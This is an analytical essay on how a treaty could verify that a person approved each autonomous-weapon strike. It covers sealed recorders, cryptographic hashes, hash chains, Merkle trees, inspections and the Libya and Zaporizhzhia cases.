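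Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, wanted to check attacks rather than inspect software. They thought it virtually impossible to prove that a program contains no autonomous option, and expected armies to refuse such an intrusive inspection. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, also favored checking attacks, adding that an army could pass a software inspection and upload a different version soon afterwards. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, explained that a state would then have to show only that a person had been in control each time it used force, not that its weapons could never act alone.

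Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, also favours checking after the fact, but mainly by examining downed drones. He argues that a drone without an AI chip very probably lacks autonomous capabilities. That inference is reasonable for a drone that has to recognise trucks on camera, but a Harpy needs no such chip to match radar frequencies. Examining wreckage doesn't require the attacker's cooperation, but it can't show which mode a dual-mode munition used. A trustworthy record of the attack could, but the attacker would have to produce it.

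### What Gubrud and Altmann would record

Mark Gubrud, then at Princeton University, and Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at TU Dortmund, wrote their proposal for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want a ban on autonomous weapons. Their treaty would require a person to select each target and start each attack. Giving a person the chance to veto an attack would not be enough, except for some defences against missiles and shells that arrive too fast for a human decision.

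The control station would record the video and other data on the operator's screen, and a camera would film the operator's hands on the controls. The station would also store the commands it received, with codes identifying the responsible operator and commander. They might carry their codes on physical keys, without which the weapon would not work. The primary record would be the part of the recording just before and during the commands to select and attack the target.

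The state would keep this record. A separate device at the station would store the time of the attack command and the record's hash, a code that would reveal any later change to the record. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because anyone could examine how its hardware and software work. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would visit periodically to copy the hashes and check that the devices were working.

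The weapon would carry a glass box too. It would record when the weapon fired and, immediately afterwards, receive the code from the control station. If the operator gave the command at 14:07:41, it could have caused a shot at 14:07:44 but not one at 14:07:39. The station's code in the weapon's box would also show that the two had been in contact.

This arrangement works for a drone that fires a missile and flies home, but a loitering munition destroys its glass box when it detonates. In Altmann's 2024 version, the munition sends its data to the control station just before the attack, and the station computes and stores both hashes. He acknowledges that someone still has to work out the rules for such weapons and study how states might cheat.

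The treaty organisation would ask for the original record once it was no longer useful to an enemy. Altmann suggests waiting some months, but probably not much longer than a year. The organisation would choose some attacks at random and investigate others that looked suspicious, for instance because a weapon had reacted too quickly for a human, or because a swarm had split into more groups than an army could plausibly have operators for. These signs would rarely help with a single munition over a fuel depot, so an inquiry into that kind of attack would more likely begin with reports of civilian deaths.

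Altmann expects the cost to be negligible because armies already routinely record remote-controlled attacks. Storage is cheap. Two minutes of video from the screen and from the camera on the operator's hands, at 5 megabits per second each, take up about 150 megabytes, so a one-terabyte disk could hold the records of 6,000 attacks. A recorder on every munition is harder to justify for cheap FPV drones, but one at the control station could serve many munitions.

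He is less convincing about what armies would have to give up. He writes that weapons that search an area for targets do not yet exist, except perhaps for early models in Libya and Ukraine, so a ban would not take away anything armies strongly depend on. But the Harpy is such a weapon, and its owners would have to scrap it or add an operator.

### How a hash works

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. One common function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the code begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence changes the beginning to ef537f25. The same file always gives the same code, but nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from the code.

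Someone who wanted to alter a sealed record without changing its code would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ versions, a number with 78 digits. A state that wanted to prepare two versions with the same code before depositing it would need only about 2¹²⁸ attempts, but this is also far beyond any computer.

### A worked engagement record

The record and codes in this example are invented. A munition has struck a fuel truck, and the army's control station has saved the following file.

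| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Munition | Serial number 0388 |
| Mode | Weapon proposes, person approves |
| Link-loss behaviour | Before approval, return; after approval, continue to the approved target |
| Software | Version 4.2, with a hash of the program |
| Link status | Connected from launch until 14:07:55 |
| Target image | Grey fuel truck, 14:07:38 |
| Approval | Operator 17, 14:07:41 |
| Random number | 64 characters, generated for this record |

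The munition hits the truck at about 14:08. At 14:20 the army calculates the file's hash, which begins 7c1e, and sends it to an outside body but keeps the file. The file includes a random number so that an enemy who obtains the hash can't work out the entries by trying every likely combination until one produces the same hash.

Eight months later, an investigator looks into the deaths of two people who were standing beside the truck. The army hands over the file, and the investigator repeats the calculation and gets the same code. If, after 14:20, an officer had changed even one digit of the approval time, the calculation would have produced an unrelated code, perhaps beginning b093.

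The match proves that the file has not changed since the deposit. Public criticism usually starts hours or days after a strike, too late for the army to add an approval to the sealed record.

The match doesn't prove that the record was true when the army made it. An officer could have typed in a false approval between 14:08 and 14:20, and the hash would then match the false version. The operator may also have pressed the button in a mode that didn't require approval. If the munition would have attacked at 14:07:50 anyway, the operator had only a veto. To check this, the investigator could ask for software version 4.2, compare its hash with the record and test whether it waits for approval.

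The match also does not prove that the record was complete. After the link failed at 14:07:55, the munition may have lost the approved truck and struck another one, and the control station would have no record of this.

An investigator can check the record against evidence the army did not control. A security camera might show that the truck at the site was red. The defenders' logs might show that they had been jamming the munition's frequencies since 14:05. The army would then have to explain how an approval got through more than two minutes later.

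A mismatched hash doesn't prove fraud, because converting the video to another format would change the hash even if the pictures looked the same. The army therefore has to preserve the original file exactly.

### Missing records and second versions

An army could also deposit accurate hashes for 39 attacks and leave out a fortieth that would embarrass it. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), which covers the security of small drones, lists hash chains and Merkle trees among the ways to protect mission records. In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the one before it. If someone removes record 23, the hash in record 24 no longer matches the record before it.

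Removing the most recent records doesn't leave such a gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a study of tamper-evident logs for AI programs that carry out long tasks, says that detecting this after an attacker has taken over the machine requires copies stored elsewhere. It adds that a single log can't reveal a fork, meaning two versions that share a beginning and then differ. An army could keep one chain in which an operator approved the attack and another in which nobody did, and later produce whichever it preferred. An outside body could prevent this by accepting only one continuous chain from each control station. The study's main tests used synthetic tasks, so they show little about how well a recorder would work in combat.

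Even an intact chain can't reveal an attack that nobody entered. Inspectors could compare the records with the stockpile, because every munition that leaves a depot should later be recorded as used in an attack, returned or lost. The army would have to show them how many munitions it had and how fast it was using them.

The deposits can give away information too. Gubrud and Altmann argue that a thief who stole the treaty organisation's codes would get only gibberish, but the time stamps stored with them could still show when and how often an army attacked. A Merkle tree would hide most of this. The army's computer hashes the records, joins the codes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process until one code remains, which the army deposits once a day. To prove later that a record was among that day's 1,000, the army needs to show only ten other codes, because ten rounds of pairing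 can combine up to 1,024 records. But a daily deposit gives a dishonest officer hours to invent an approval, whereas a deposit after each attack might leave only minutes.

The same method would let the army reveal part of a record. If it hashed each field separately, with its own random number, it could show the investigator the mode and the approval without handing over the video.

### Recorders that the army cannot rewrite

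None of these methods stops a crew from entering false data at the start. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares a log produced by an operator's own software to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. The logbook may be accurate, but readers have to trust the crew. A flight data recorder is more credible because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. The paper recommends using both a software log and sealed hardware, since the log records who authorised what and the hardware confirms the identity of the system that wrote it.

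In a drone control station, a sealed recorder could take the signal directly from the operator's button and hash each event as it happened. An officer would then have no time to add an approval before the record was hashed. The recorder still couldn't show whether the operator had looked at the target before pressing the button.

Who built the recorder would matter more than its price. An army would suspect that a foreign-built recorder was being used to spy on it, while its enemies would suspect that a domestic one had been designed to produce false records. The glass box's open design is meant to satisfy both sides, but someone would still have to check that the box in the station was built to that design.

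### No link before impact

Altmann's version for munitions that destroy themselves depends on a working link. A hash is only 32 bytes, so it might get through when video could not, but sending it alone would be pointless because nobody could recompute the hash once the explosion had destroyed the video.

The best remedy is a launch-side record, in which the crew would seal the mission file before take-off, including the search area, hours, target classes and link-loss behaviour. If the file set the munition to attack any truck it found after losing the link, and the station's log shows that the link failed before anyone had approved a target, the attack was autonomous. If the file set it to return, an attack after the link failed points to a malfunction or a false record. The crew also has less reason to falsify the file before take-off, when they don't yet know whether the attack will go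 wrong.

Keeping the mission file requires little extra equipment, since somebody has to load the mission from a computer anyway. But crews near the front would have to preserve data that they might otherwise wipe to keep it from the enemy. The file also can't show what the munition's sensors detected. A memory chip tough enough to survive the explosion could, but it would add weight and expense, and it would usually land where the enemy could pick it up.

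### Records that only the attacker holds

A deposited hash stops a state from quietly changing a record, but doesn't force the state to hand the record over. The remedy is for the state to commit, before the attack, to producing any record that an outside body requests. Refusing would then break that commitment, but wouldn't prove which mode the crew had used.

Gubrud would have inspectors make routine random checks as well as inquire into suspicious attacks. Random checks are better at catching habitual cheating than a single cover-up. If an army had altered 20 of 1,000 records after depositing the hashes, inspectors who opened 50 at random would have about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. If it had altered only one, the chance would be 5 percent. Inspectors therefore also need the right to demand the record of a particular strike.

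No treaty organisation exists to make such demands, and the further talks that states agreed to in November may not produce a binding treaty. Altmann suggests that, until there is a treaty, a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm on request that a recording is authentic. This would be cheap, but states could choose not to take part.

AMC Insights (2026), a publication of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, proposes that willing states agree on rules among themselves without waiting for consensus in Geneva, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did. Such a coalition could run a depository for its members. At first, the depository would mainly cover the states with the least to hide, but it could show whether the method works.

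AMC Insights also found that the most durable verification regimes arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. Outsiders may have no other way to learn which mode a dual-mode munition used, but an undetected autonomous strike on a truck doesn't threaten a state's survival as a hidden nuclear missile might. Governments therefore have less reason to accept inspections.

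Armies could start by keeping better records. heise's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that that year's REAIM conference, an international meeting on military AI, recommended that militaries document how they make decisions when they use automated weapons. The advice is voluntary, and an army could follow it without sealing the records or showing them to anyone.

### Software that changes after inspection

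An inspection in March is little help if a unit installs new software in April. According to Small Wars Journal, military institutions were built around hardware and have done little to adapt to weapons whose capabilities an update can expand within a week. An army could deposit a hash of each software version before using it and keep a copy of the program. Investigators would then test only the versions involved in disputed strikes, which would be far less intrusive than inspecting every update.

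An outsider would also have to know that the munition ran the software version it reported, because a modified program can report the old version number. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that could sign a certificate stating which model produced an output from which input. In a munition, such a certificate might link the decision to dive to a particular program and camera image.

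*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states could use secure hardware to prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls the idea speculative and describes preventing someone from replacing the chip during a conflict as "a very difficult problem". An army would also have to buy special chips and trust their supplier.

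Separate hardware variants would be a simpler remedy. One variant could have a fuse that armed only after a signal from the operator, while another could attack without one. Inspectors could trace the wiring, and a serial number in the wreckage might show which variant the army had used. But the army would have to pay for two production lines, and a crew supplied only with the first variant could not switch to autonomous attack when jamming began. The signal would also have to be tied to the image of a particular target, or a crew could send it straight after launch and let the munition select the target.

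### Improvised weapons and non-state users

Gubrud and Altmann's proposal that states register every remotely operated weapon looks unrealistic in Ukraine, where, according to Kallenborn, both sides have built and fielded more than a million drones. Kallenborn also notes that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball guns at home, so a unit's workshop could presumably add a search function without telling headquarters. Limiting the supply of computers would be difficult too, because, according to Tom's Hardware, American export controls on data-centre chips do not cover small modules such as the Jetson Orin.

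For an army's improvised weapons, a recorder at the control station is more practical than one on each drone. The army would have to forbid crews from flying with unapproved stations and enforce the rule at the front. Where it didn't, investigators would have to rely on wreckage. But data from improvised drones may be easier to read than data from factory-made ones if the builders don't use encryption.

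Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports a warning from the UN human rights office that, without a ban, autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations. Such groups are unlikely to let inspectors copy their hashes. A state that arms such a group could supply only a variant that needs an operator's approval, and keep a sealed record of the hardware and software it delivered. This restriction would reduce the weapon's military value, and the group might still modify it. For weapons that a group builds itself, investigators would need a captured computer, a defector or data from a company whose products the group used.

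### The missing records from Libya and Zaporizhzhia

The control station's log for one identified Kargu-2 attack in Libya would have shown which mode was used, provided that it recorded the setting and any operator's approval. The Government of National Accord would have had to release the log if Libyan crews flew the munition, or Turkey if its own personnel did. UNIDIR's doubt that more technical information would necessarily have made the story clearer is fair for the weapon's specifications, but a log would have recorded how a crew used it. If the log were released now, readers would have to trust that its owner had not changed it since 2020, because nobody is publicly known to have deposited its hash then.

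For Zaporizhzhia, the decisive record is the software and mission file on the drone that killed the three civilians, including any rule that made it dive when it recognised a propane tank. Russia could release the original from the launch crew's computer. Ukraine may already have a copy, if the unencrypted module that its officials described to Kramer came from the fatal drone. In that case, Ukraine could let an independent laboratory copy the memory and publish its hash. The hash would reveal only later changes to the data, so Ukraine would also need to release custody records showing who has handled the module since 6 July.
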